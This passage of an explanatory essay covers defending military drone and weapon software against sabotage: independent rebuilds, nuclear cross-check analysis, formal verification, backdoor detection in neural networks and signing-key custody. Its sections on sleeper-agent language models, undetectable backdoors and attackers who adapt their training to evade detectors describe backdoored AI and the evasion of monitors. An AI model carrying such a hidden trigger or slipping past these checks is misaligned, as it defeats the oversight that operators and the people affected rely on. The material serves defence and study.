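A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source. The check is more complicated for the drone program, because its compiler probably runs on a PC and produces code for a different processor, and so does not compile itself. The army could check the PC compiler this way, then use it to rebuild the drone compiler and compare the result with the copy it has been using.

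### Buying compilers blind

The Air Force's nuclear manual requires developers to acquire compilers, the tools that turn source into machine code, in a way that prevents anyone from planting malicious code through them. Verifiers should confirm that the developers used "blind buys" or another method that kept the toolmaker, and any malicious actor, from recognizing that the tools were for a nuclear weapon. Verifiers may skip this check if the program's plan for managing supply-chain risk covers the tools. The manual does not require compilers to be certified, but they should be mature and come from a reputable source. The Air Force's safety office may reject some of them based on threat intelligence.

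A blind buy works because most attackers want to avoid discovery. A toolmaker who knows the customer can tamper with that customer's copy alone, but one who doesn't has to tamper with every copy, which gives thousands of users a chance to find the change. The verifiers also have to get their tools from the original provider rather than the developers, so that an attacker who tampers with the developers' copy does not automatically reach theirs.

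An attack like Thompson's could still work, because his compiler behaved normally until it recognized a particular program. A toolmaker could sell everybody the same compiler, designed to tamper only with code that looks like a weapon's. The Air Force expects developers and verifiers to use the same tools, which makes their files comparable, but this compiler would give both of them the same malicious output. Diverse double-compiling can detect such an attack if the supplier provides the compiler's source. A blind buy doesn't require the source, so the two precautions work well together.

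### Obstacles in defense programs

Debian can invite anyone to run a rebuilder, but the source of weapon-control firmware is often secret, so only a few cleared organizations can rebuild it, and the developers may work closely with all of them. A government laboratory with its own network and staff would be a better choice than another office of the same contractor. The open-source parts of the ground station also need care because, according to the documentation on docs.rs, rebuilders can see which packages and updates a user asks about. A foreign intelligence service might learn from such requests what the army is about to install. The army can avoid this by rebuilding those packages itself.

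A proprietary compiler may also write a license number into its output or run only on one registered computer, and the army cannot fix the compiler without the vendor's help. For an unusual processor, there may be no second compiler to check the first against.

The army cannot compile software itself if the contractor withholds the source code. Nuclear developers may use open-source or commercial software only if its source is available and they have reviewed all of it, although the manual allows an exception for certain real-time operating systems. Other programs have to negotiate for the source in the contract, before they depend on the supplier. A contractor who refuses to hand it over might still agree to compile it on a government computer while inspectors watch. That would expose a compromised build server at the contractor's factory, but it would not detect sabotage that a dishonest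 contractor had already put in the source.

Weapons also stay in service for decades, and old software becomes hard to rebuild. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 past versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Most that still compiled produced identical files, but many no longer compiled, mainly because a component had disappeared. In *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch*, cen (2026) quotes kpcyrd's view that once a release can no longer be rebuilt, the original confirmations remain valid unless the rebuilders colluded, but nobody can prove the match to an auditor. The army should store the compiler, every component and the build machine's image with each release.

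Programmable chips, whose logic engineers load from a file, need different checks. The software that lays out a design on the chip often makes random choices, which engineers can make repeatable by fixing the random seed. The Air Force requires verifiers to confirm that the loaded file matches the design's source. One way is to compare the lists of logic gates and connections just before the tools create that file. If the logic is permanently built into the chip, there is no final file to hash, so verifiers must show that the finished chip is logically equivalent to the source. They should also look for circuits added after the design went to the manufacturer.

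The target-recognition weights are the hardest part of the software to reproduce. Training adds up many rounded numbers, and the order of the additions affects the result. On an ordinary computer, 1 + 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors divide such sums among thousands of circuits, and the order can vary from run to run. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end with different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training and may work only on identical hardware.

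If training can't be repeated exactly, the army could save the weights at regular intervals, have an independent team repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training, and check that the results are close to the saved weights. This would expose someone who replaced all the weights. Small malicious edits might still pass as rounding differences, as Liu and Tsai found when they allowed a tolerance for compressed models. The army can still require an exact repeat of the compression step and of the ordinary code around the network, which a saboteur might otherwise find easier to tamper with.

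### Sabotaged source

Rebuilding software from sabotaged source code reproduces the sabotage. Levsen's talk on Debian makes the same point, that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly. If Bob approves the altitude fix without noticing the four lines that shut down the motors, three independent servers will compile those lines and report the same hash. The matching hashes will correctly show that the firmware matches its source, but they may also make the approvers more confident in firmware that grounds the fleet.

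For the same reason, the drone program's rebuilders should start from the reviewed commit rather than a release package. Rebuilders who started from the XZ Utils release package, which contained a hidden script, would all have produced the same backdoored result.

If that commit itself contains malicious code, someone has to find it by examining the software for behavior that nobody asked for.

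## Searching the software for sabotage

Finding unrequested behavior, such as the four lines of code that stop the drones' motors on a certain date, is much harder than confirming requested behavior. A nuclear missile raises the same problem, because it must not launch without its authorization codes. In a research proposal that appears on Inknowvation, the contractor Analytic Design Laboratories calls such prohibitions negative requirements and notes that engineers conventionally regard them as untestable.

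Suppose a saboteur's code activates on one date in the next ten years, and testers simulate 1,000 drone flights, each on a random date in that period. They have about a 24% chance of hitting the saboteur's date. If the trigger also requires the drone to be in one particular square of a map with 10,000 squares, the chance falls to about 1 in 36,500. Running more flights doesn't help much, because the saboteur can just as easily add a third condition.

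### Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis

The US Air Force has a procedure for this problem in nuclear weapons, called Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). In its other form of independent nuclear verification, the Department of the Air Force has verifiers check that software meets the safety requirements, on the assumption that any faults are accidents. In a cross-check they do the same work but also assume that somebody may have planted a fault. They must show that the system performs its authorized functions when it receives authorization, "and nothing else". In outline:

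1. The verifiers write their own requirements and tests for finding sabotage. They may see the developers' versions only after they have finished, so a saboteur among the developers cannot steer them.
2. They assemble their own tools, and take from the developers only what they need to duplicate the developers' setup.
3. They examine the source code, then run the software on the weapon's own type of hardware, or a proven equivalent, with data that represents real operations.
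4. They finish with the independent rebuild and bit-for-bit comparison described earlier.
5. They report each fault without revealing which test found it. If a fault looks deliberate, they report it directly to the Air Force Safety Center, which certifies the software, so nobody in the program can hold the report back.

Every verifier signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the team may not share its methods or plans with the developers. The verifiers must also guard against sabotage of the cross-check itself. They keep the source, tools and tests in a system that records every change so that its author cannot later deny making it.

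In the drone program, the verifiers might start at the motor controls and trace the code backwards. Suppose eleven places in the flight firmware can set the motor speed to zero. Ten of them run after a landing, a fault or an operator's command, but the eleventh runs on a certain date, and somebody has to explain why. A tool can also list every line that no test has run, which would include the date-triggered shutdown.

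A careful saboteur could stay off that list by multiplying the motor speed by a number that equals 1 until a chosen date and 0 afterwards. The line would run on every flight and do no harm in any test, so the verifiers also need someone to read it and ask why the motor speed depends on the date. According to the manual, running the software is more likely than analysis to reveal abnormal behavior, particularly in complex systems. That is probably true of accidental faults, but code with a hidden trigger is designed to behave normally when testers run it.

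The verifiers must be independent of the developers, so the two may not belong to the same company. If both are in government, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command (one of the Air Force's largest divisions) or of an agency. The developers may not take on a former verifier for the same program for three years or the length of the last release cycle, whichever is longer, but a contractor can hire the person for other work.

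The manual sets no such gap in the other direction, so this rule would not stop a programmer who had planted something from joining the team that looks for it. The program office also chooses the verifiers, subject to the safety center's approval. An office under pressure to deliver may prefer verifiers who don't cause delays.

The Air Force calls for a cross-check of any software that:

- starts, affects or validates a Critical Signal, such as the order to arm a weapon or make it safe;
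- shares unpartitioned memory, or a programmable chip, with software that affects one;
- protects the weapon by itself, with no human involved, unless another approved agency has certified it;
- would normally need a cross-check, and now runs on a different processor or comes from changed build tools.

A program can also fall under the rule because it merges inputs that are harmless on their own. If a weapon combines two independent navigation sources, such as radar and motion sensors, the sources may not need independent verification, but the software that merges them probably needs a cross-check. The drones' code for combining satellite and camera positions is similar, since an error there could put a village on the wrong side of the attack boundary.

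When a program changes software that needs a cross-check, the verifiers have to analyze both the change and every component that connects to the software. This is sensible because a harmless-looking change can alter what another component does, but it means that even small updates take a lot of work to verify.

### Cost and the F-35A dispute

There is little public evidence on cost. The Air Force awarded Northrop Grumman $99.1 million for independent testing of software and hardware for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop to Test USAF Hardware, Software for Nuclear Safety Compliance*. The contract covers cross-check analysis and several other kinds of evaluation, so the total is an upper limit on the cost of the cross-check for that missile.

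The best-documented result concerns the F-35A fighter, which the U.S. Air Force wanted to certify to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb. Its software went through independent verification and validation, which *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)* lists as an alternative to NSCCA with the same requirement for independence. The government had no F-35A test laboratory because the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, owned the equipment and software. In their final report of June 2021, the verifiers wrote that the company had been reluctant to give them full access to its source code and laboratories. It did, however, supply the code for the aircraft's nuclear role and engineers who set up and ran the laboratory.

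That October, the safety center complained that the work violated the independence rules. After further correspondence, it accepted the work and certified the aircraft's nuclear safety design in July 2022, 13 months after the verifiers' report.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) concluded that the verifiers had remained independent, based partly on interviews and a report in which they attested to it. Colonel Andrew Lazar, the Air Force's chief of weapons safety, replied that the documents showed the opposite. The inspector general answered that the safety center had not identified any rule that anyone had broken, and that the manual did not define technical, managerial or financial independence.

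Lazar has the better argument about the purpose of the rule. A saboteur among the engineers who ran the laboratory could have influenced what the verifiers saw. Nobody has reported that this happened, and the inspector general did not assess the technical quality of the verification. Officials promised a clearer manual by April 2025 but were still rewriting it that June, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

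These records do not show whether the verifiers have ever caught a saboteur. The F-35A case shows that the original contract should secure a test laboratory as well as the source code, because without both the verifiers will depend on the people they are supposed to check.

### The HACMS helicopter

Formal verification approaches negative requirements differently. Engineers write an exact specification, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program follows it. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every input, including every date.

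The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried this on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a "red team" of professional hackers broke into the original version in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

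Boeing's engineers then divided the mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera, into isolated partitions. A small operating system core called seL4 keeps the partitions apart. Researchers had proved that its 10,000 lines of code always behave as specified, and that software in one partition cannot change data in another, or gain new access to it, unless the security policy allows it. For one type of processor, the proof extends to the compiled program, so a malicious compiler could not have broken these guarantees unnoticed.

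In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe another proof about the helicopter's design. Several ground stations can share control of the aircraft, each with its own level of authority. An automated tool verified that the aircraft does not act on messages from a station without enough authority, a negative requirement much like the one about missile codes. The tool checked a model of the system, however, and relied on other methods to show that the smallest components matched the model.

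The red team received the source code, compiled programs, design documents and analysis results. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, it had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The engineers then gave it full administrator rights inside the camera's partition. It could not get out of the partition or disrupt anything else.

In February 2017 the team attacked the helicopter in two ways while it flew with a safety pilot on board, and both attacks failed. The team tried to disable the camera with a virus that would spread from a USB device through the mission computer, and tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace with sabotaged camera software.

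DARPA describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, which slightly overstates the result. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that no proof covered the whole system and that the last part of the security argument was informal. Cofer and colleagues add that most of the tool that assembled the final software was unverified, and that the flight computer kept a commercial operating system without such proofs. The test was still severe, because the attackers had every document and a foothold on board.

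The attack through the camera software resembles sabotage by a supplier, and isolation contained it. Isolation would not stop the four lines in the drone's flight firmware, because that code is supposed to control the motors. The engineers rewrote critical parts of the helicopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors, but setting a motor's speed to zero is not a memory error. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that every command from an authorized user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft.

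To catch the shutdown, the army would need a proof that the motors never stop in flight except under listed conditions. A saboteur could try to add a condition to the list. But a reviewer is much more likely to notice an odd entry on a one-page list than an odd line in the helicopter's flight-control program, which has roughly 40,000 lines.

The air-vehicle project cost $18 million over four and a half years in the 2010s, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*, and the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code on a small quadcopter. AI programs that write machine-checked proofs have probably made the work cheaper since then, but people still have to decide what to prove.

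### Backdoors that testers cannot find

Neither approach works well on the target-recognition weights. Verifiers cannot read them like source code, and nobody has an exact specification of what a tank looks like. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no practical test will find.

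A backdoor can be defined as an altered model together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer by slightly changing the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the altered model from an unaltered one. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take an impossibly long time on large models.

Their first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, the same mathematics that protects the drones' firmware. The altered model checks whether tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves like the original. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. An inspector who can examine the weights might still find the part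 of the network that checks signatures.

The second construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell the rigged numbers from truly random ones, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers two simple types of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. Networks that recognize tanks usually have many layers, so it is unknown whether the same trick would work on the drones.

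Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several defenses, each with a weakness:

- The army can add random noise to each image, which may destroy the attacker's tiny changes. This works only if the army knows roughly how large those changes are.
- It can train the delivered model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this.
- It can supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the trainer used them. Producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and it does not help if the trainer also designed the training method.

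The third suits an armed force that trains its own models, because the verifiers can easily choose the random numbers. Proving that the trainer used them is harder, since training runs often do not repeat exactly.

An attacker with less access has less power to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples, such as a contractor who marks photographs as "tank" or "ambulance". The model must learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many correctly labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could learn every trigger that worked for the attacker.

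But the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and an army that has them has usually either found the backdoor already or been harmed by it, so Kaneko's result is more useful for preventing a second attack than the first. The result does not cover an engineer who edits the weights or rigs the random numbers, so the army should watch the few people who run the training more closely than the many who label images.

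### How well detectors work

Researchers have recently built detectors for less perfect backdoors, mostly in language models. The results may not apply to a network that recognizes tanks, but the triggers are similar. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agent" experiments in which models passed standard safety tests but stopped behaving helpfully when their input gave a certain year.

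Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, searches for triggers without advance information about what they are or what they do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass all 13 about one time in 18. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers, such as a particular phrase, and may miss those that depend on context.

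These figures also come from tests against attackers who had not adapted to the detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read the trigger from a language model's weights without running the model. The method recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attackers changed their training to evade it, it recovered none of the phrase in any of 16 backdoors, and the change did not weaken the backdoors. An insider in the drone program could download a published detector and keep adjusting the weights until they passed.

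Verifiers also cannot assume that sabotage depends on a separate part of the network that they could remove. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied a trigger that makes a model switch languages. Of the ten components most involved in processing the trigger, three to six, depending on the model, were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Removing these shared components would probably damage the model's normal work.

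A partial result can still give investigators a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method never found the exact trigger, but its top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". If a similar search on the drones' network kept returning images of vehicles with a white stripe, the verifiers would know to photograph vehicles with that marking next.

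Other detectors monitor a model while it runs and flag inputs that seem to activate a backdoor. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) was nearly perfect on a complex trigger, while two older detectors did little better than guessing. It was perfect on a model that the researchers had trained to evade the older kind of detector. On a drone, the detector would raise an alarm only as the network was identifying a target, so the firmware would have to hold fire until an operator had looked at the image. The detector would also have to run on the drone's small processor.

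### Checking drones that change every week

The nuclear method relies on releases being rare. If the army updates its drones every week, it can still organize a cross-check the same way, but it can't analyze each release as deeply.

| Part of the nuclear method | Use on weekly drone updates | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verifiers who report sabotage directly | Keep, with a permanent team | Little except money |
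| Hiring gap | Keep; with weekly releases it is always three years | Some experienced recruits |
| Secret tests | Keep, but change them often | Some secrecy, because each rejection gives the developers a clue |
| Recompiling and comparing | Keep and automate | Nothing for code; exact repetition for most training |
| Examining all the source | Only for weapon-control firmware, whenever it changes; otherwise read the changes and the code they affect | A good chance of finding sabotage spread over several updates |
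| Analyzing every connected component | Twice a year, and whenever weapon-control firmware changes | Early warning of harmful combinations |
| Showing that the software does "nothing else" | Attempt for weapon-control firmware only | Any such assurance for the weights |

Reading speed is the main constraint. At 200 lines an hour, five people could read a 40,000-line flight program once in a 40-hour week, with no time left for testing. Reading only the changes is much faster, but a saboteur can split the code for the motor shutdown across several updates. One update might record the date in the flight log, and another, two months later, might add an adjustable factor to the motor speed. A third might connect the date to that factor, and by then the verifiers may have forgotten the first update. So at each update they should again trace everything that can affect the motors, which a tool can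 do quickly, and investigate any new connection.

Weekly releases also give an insider up to 52 chances a year to learn what the verifiers catch, while a nuclear developer may wait years for a second attempt. The verifiers can hold back some of their tests each week. They should also treat a series of odd faults from one programmer as possible sabotage, even if each looks like an accident.

An army can cross-check its weapon-control firmware almost fully if the firmware runs on a separate processor and seldom changes. The small guard program that limits where and when a drone may fire is also a good candidate for formal proof, because its rules are short enough to specify exactly.

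The army gives up the most assurance on the weights. In a week, verifiers can choose the random numbers for training, run several detectors, and test the compressed network on secret photographs, including some of vehicles with unusual paint, stripes and stickers. These checks would catch careless saboteurs and some careful ones. But the engineer who trains the network could still hide a trigger that they all miss, and the guard program would only limit the damage. If the army cannot accept that risk in a crowded area, it should use older weights that have been tested there for months, even if they recognize fewer of the enemy's new decoys.

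## Keeping the signing keys

After the verifiers finish, someone signs the approved files, and from then on the drones rely on the signature. A thief who copies the signing key can bypass the code review, the independent rebuild and the search for sabotage, because the drones will accept the thief's signature as the army's. An insider can do the same without stealing the key, by having the wrong file signed with it. Armed forces have good methods for preventing theft of the key, but these do much less to prevent its misuse.

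### From the root key to the release key

Certificate authorities normally form a hierarchy. Every drone leaves the factory with the public half of a root key. The root key signs certificates for a few lower authorities, which certify others in turn, and only the keys at the bottom sign software. The lower keys are used more often, so they are easier to steal, but they are also easier to replace.

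The Department of Defense's *X.509 Certificate Policy* (2025), version 11 of the rules for the department's certificate authorities, sets a maximum life for each level.

| Key | What it signs | Longest use of the private key | Longest life of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Certificates of intermediate authorities | 30 years | 30 years |
| Intermediate authority | Certificates of subordinate authorities | 10 years | 10 years |
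| Subordinate authority | Certificates of people, machines and code signers | 6 years | 6 years |
| Code-signing key | Software | 13 months | 6 years |

The root is offline, meaning its computer has no network connection. Staff carry a request in and the signed certificate out, so an attacker on the network cannot reach the key.

A code-signing certificate stays valid after its key is retired because drones may still need to verify year-old software. The signer must stop using the key after 13 months, but a drone normally checks only the certificate's dates, and a signature does not prove when it was made. A thief who copies the key in its fifth month could therefore keep signing for more than five years, unless the army revokes the certificate and every drone receives the revocation.

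### Creating a key and backing it up

The hardware security module (HSM) that guards a signing key is a small computer with its own memory and source of random numbers. It accepts commands to create a key, export the public half and sign a hash, but none to export the private half in readable form. Under FIPS 140, the US standard for these devices, Level 2 hardware shows visible marks if someone has tampered with it, while Level 3 physical protection is also meant to stop the intruder, for example by erasing the keys when someone opens the cover.

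The officers create an important key at a key ceremony, a scripted meeting with witnesses. For the drones' root key, it might go like this:

1. An administrator and a second officer check the seals on a new HSM and connect it to a laptop that has never been on a network.
2. They tell the HSM to create a key. It keeps the private half and outputs the public half.
3. Everyone present writes down the public key's hash. The drone factory later compares its copy with this hash, so nobody can substitute a different key on the way.
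4. The HSM encrypts a copy of the private key, and the officers load it into another HSM for storage at a different site.
5. Both officers sign a record of every step.
6. They lock the HSMs and the access cards in separate safes.

The department's policy requires two people and a signed record when most certificate authorities create a key. An independent party must also watch the key being created or examine the record.

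A well-run ceremony can still produce a weak key if the random numbers are poor. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes hundreds of RSA keys in real use whose secret bits were mostly zeros, many of them because of one software bug. Trail of Bits and a colleague could quickly work out the private keys. The pattern was also visible in the public keys, so officers can test for it before the drone factory installs anything.

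The policy requires certificate authorities to back up their signing keys, with at most two copies, each controlled by two people. It forbids ordinary certificate holders, including code signers, from backing up a signing key just in case they lose it. This is sensible in a hierarchy, because if the HSM that holds the release key burns, the authority can certify a new key the next day, and there was never a spare copy to steal. A lost root key is much harder to replace, because every drone has to receive a new one by a route that does not depend on the old one.

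### How the release key compares

Under the policy, authorities should divide work among several roles "so that any malicious activity requires collusion". Officers approve certificates, administrators run the equipment, and auditors read the logs. Two people must take part whenever staff create, activate or back up an authority's key; one must be an administrator, and neither may be an auditor. The people who jointly control the key may not collect the logs. An insider trying to misuse an authority's key and hide the evidence would probably need several accomplices.

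These rules do not extend to the key that signs the software.

| Rule | Key of a certificate authority | Code-signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Level 2, with Level 3 physical protection | Level 2 |
| Creating the key | Two people, with an independent check | No second person required |
| Activating the key | Two people | The holder, usually with a PIN |
| Backup | Required, under two-person control | Forbidden if only for recovery |

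The first column leaves out "internal" authorities, which issue certificates only to machines on the department's own networks. Internal authorities have no two-person rule, so the drones should never accept a code-signing certificate that depends on such an authority.

The policy also says that only the certificate holder may have access to a signing key. This keeps colleagues from using the key, but it also gives one person sole control of it. Where several people do the same job, the Department of Defense prefers that each has a separate key. As a last resort they may share one, but a sponsor must then record who held it and when. Sharing is worse than having a single holder, because each person can sign alone and the signature does not show who did.

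Contractors and other outsiders can buy approved code-signing certificates under similar terms. WidePoint-ORC's *ECA Hardware Code Signing and ECA Token Code Signing Requests* explains that the key must be on a smartcard and that applicants must apply in their own names, with photo identification, proof of citizenship and a letter of authorization. The letter authorizes the applicant, but afterwards anyone with the card and PIN can sign any file.

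Lighter rules for code-signing keys are reasonable for office software, because a thief who steals one can only sign programs, while a thief who steals an authority key can impersonate anybody. For the drones, the difference in harm nearly disappears, because one malicious release reaches all 2,000. The policy sets minimum requirements, so the drone program can and should require two people for its release key as well.

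The rules are least strict for machines, whose keys may work without a PIN because nobody is there to type one. The Department of Defense's *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023) counts artificial intelligence bots among the "non-person entities" that log in to the department's networks. The drones' signing service should therefore never sign software on the authority of a machine's certificate alone.

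### What an HSM does not prevent

An HSM protects very well against the kind of theft that MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, suffered in 2023. Extortionists broke into the company and published stolen files, including private keys for signing firmware. Some of the keys were for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware at startup. The manufacturer permanently sets the trusted Boot Guard key in each machine, so MSI could not replace it in computers it had already sold. If MSI had created these keys in an HSM and never exported them, the thieves would not have found them among its files.

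An HSM doesn't stop an authorized caller from misusing the key, because it signs whatever that caller submits. It usually receives only a hash, a few dozen bytes that look equally random whether they come from the altitude fix or from firmware that shuts down the motors. An attacker who controls an authorized account can therefore misuse the key without stealing it, as the Binance thieves did when they ran a script against the exchange's signing service.

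Requiring two people to activate the key gives them little control over what it signs while it is active. If two officers insert their cards at 8:00 and the HSM stays active until they log out at 17:00, the build server can request one signature or a thousand in those nine hours, and all of them will count as made under two-person control. The policy requires staff to log out after use, or the device to log them out after a period of inactivity, but a busy signing service will not be idle long enough to trigger the timeout. For weapon firmware, the army should configure the HSM to demand both cards for each signature and then deactivate the key. The officers must also be able to see which file they are signing, on a screen that the build server does not control.

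### Three ways to split authority

The requirement for two cards is still only a setting on one device, and an administrator might change it. The army can instead split the power to sign so that no single device or person has all of it.

With secret sharing, each officer holds a piece of the key and a quorum can put it back together. Take the toy RSA key from earlier, 7, and suppose any two of three officers should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is on a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 13 becomes 2. The army picks a random step, such as 3, and adds it to the key once for the first officer, twice for the second and three times for the third:

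7 + 3 = 10; 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2; 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

The shares are 10, 2 and 5. The second and third officers can subtract their shares to find the step, 5 − 2 = 3. They then go back two steps from 2 to −4, which is 7 on this clock, and 7 is the key. One officer alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a step that would produce the same share. For larger quorums, a curve replaces the straight line of equal steps. The weakness is that the officers must reassemble the whole key each time they use it, so whoever controls the machine that does this can keep a copy.

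With a threshold signature, the officers never reassemble the key. RSA allows a simple version in which both of two officers must take part. Split 7 into 3 + 4 and give each part to a different HSM. The firmware's hash is 4 and the public number is 33, as before:

4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31.

4⁴ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 25.

31 × 25 = 775, which leaves a remainder of 16.

That 16 is the same signature that the undivided key produced earlier. The drone checks it in the usual way, and nothing in the signature shows that two devices made it. Neither 31 nor 25 is a valid signature by itself. Letting any two of three officers sign requires more mathematics. Anyone who splits a finished key sees all of it, so the devices should generate their parts jointly.

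The last method gives each signer a complete and separate key. The drone holds all the public keys and runs a file only if enough signers, for example two of three, have signed its hash.

| Method | Where the whole key exists | What the drone checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | On one machine, whenever the officers use it | One signature | That machine can copy the key |
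| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the devices generate it jointly | One signature | Complex software, and a poor fit with some quantum-resistant methods |
| Separate signatures | There is no single key | Several signatures, and how many are valid | The drone needs new public keys when the signers change |

Secret sharing suits the backup of a root key, which officers might restore once in ten years on an offline machine. Separate signatures suit new drones, because the drone itself can enforce the rule that several parties must sign. The signers can also use different makes of HSM at different sites, so a fault in one product does not expose all their keys. Threshold signatures are most useful for weapons already in service whose hardware can check only one RSA signature, because the army can split control of the signing key among several parties without modifying the weapon.

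None of the three helps if one pipeline account can call every HSM, because an attacker who controls that account would only need to make two or three requests instead of one.

### NSA's move to new signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate a private key from the public one for both common types of key, RSA and elliptic-curve. Nobody has built such a machine, but estimates of the size required have fallen. The Quantum Insider's *Q-Day Just Got Closer* (2026) reports that the figure for RSA has dropped from 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to fewer than one million, and possibly below 100,000 with newer designs.

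The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for cryptography on US national security systems, which include weapons. Its current list of approved methods is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). For signing software, it allows three:

- ML-DSA, a general-purpose method based on problems about grids of points called lattices;
- LMS, which uses only hash functions and can make a fixed number of signatures;
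- XMSS, which is similar to LMS.

NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out larger RSA keys as a substitute for quantum-resistant algorithms. The agency treats firmware as more urgent than most other uses because devices often cannot change how they check it. For example, a drone built with an RSA check fixed in its start-up chip may still be flying in 2050.

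In 2024 the agency wanted programs to prefer the new signing methods by 2025, where available, and to use only those by 2030. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) gives the default dates for whole systems.

| Year | Default requirement |
|---|---|
| 2027 | New acquisitions must be quantum-resistant |
| 2030 | All equipment should be capable of it |
| 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant |

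The first of these dates is January 1, 2027. The DoD also plans to set up a quantum-resistant root that year. The DoD's certificate policy allows a root to last 30 years, but its table of minimum key sizes covers only RSA and elliptic curves, so the current roots will probably be in use for much less time than that.

Stern also stresses that a partial change does little to improve identity checks. A drone that accepts either an RSA signature or an LMS one is only as secure as RSA, because an attacker will forge whichever is easier. During the changeover, the army can sign each release both ways so that old drones can check the RSA signature and new drones can check the LMS one. The new drones should ignore the RSA signature from the day they are built.

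The draft NSA standard *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for Certificates* (Jenkins, 2026) requires authorities to sign every certificate with ML-DSA and does not allow a certificate to contain an LMS key. A program that uses LMS must therefore install the public key in the device by some other route. In the drones, the start-up chip could hold an LMS key and use it only to check the bootloader, which seldom changes. The bootloader could then check everything else with ML-DSA keys and ordinary certificates. An LMS public key takes up about 50 bytes, compared with 2,592 for the approved form of ML-DSA, which matters in a chip with little permanent memory.

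### Why an LMS key must never sign twice

LMS is built from one-time keys, each of which can safely sign only one file. A simplified version shows what goes wrong if a signer uses one twice. Suppose a file's hash is one digit from 0 to 9. The signer picks two secret numbers, A and B, and hashes each nine times in a row. The two results are the public key. To sign the digit 3, the signer publishes A hashed 3 times and B hashed 6 times, since 9 − 3 = 6. The drone hashes the first value 6 more times and the second 3 more times, and checks that the results match the public key.

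An attacker can move forward along a chain by hashing again, but cannot go back. The second chain prevents the attacker from using this to forge a signature. To forge one on the digit 5, the attacker needs A hashed 5 times, which is easy to get from A hashed 3 times, but also needs B hashed 4 times and has only B hashed 6 times.

If the signer then uses the same key to sign the digit 8, the new signature publishes A hashed 8 times and B hashed once. An attacker can take the earlier published point on each chain, A hashed 3 times and B hashed once, and hash forward to a valid signature on any digit from 3 to 8. A forged signature on 5 therefore passes the check, although nobody with the key approved that file.

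Real LMS hashes have many digits, so two signatures do not let the attacker sign every file. But the attacker can add meaningless bytes to a malicious file until its hash is one that the two signatures let them sign, and an ordinary computer could probably find such a file.

LMS arranges many one-time keys in a tree so that one public key can verify more than one signature. The signer hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. That last hash is the public key in the drone. Each signature contains the one-time signature, the one-time key's position in the tree and the few hashes the drone needs to recompute the last hash. A tree of height *h* holds 2ʰ one-time keys.

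| Height | Signatures | 20 components signed weekly | One signature a week for each of 2,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 51 weeks | Not enough for one week |
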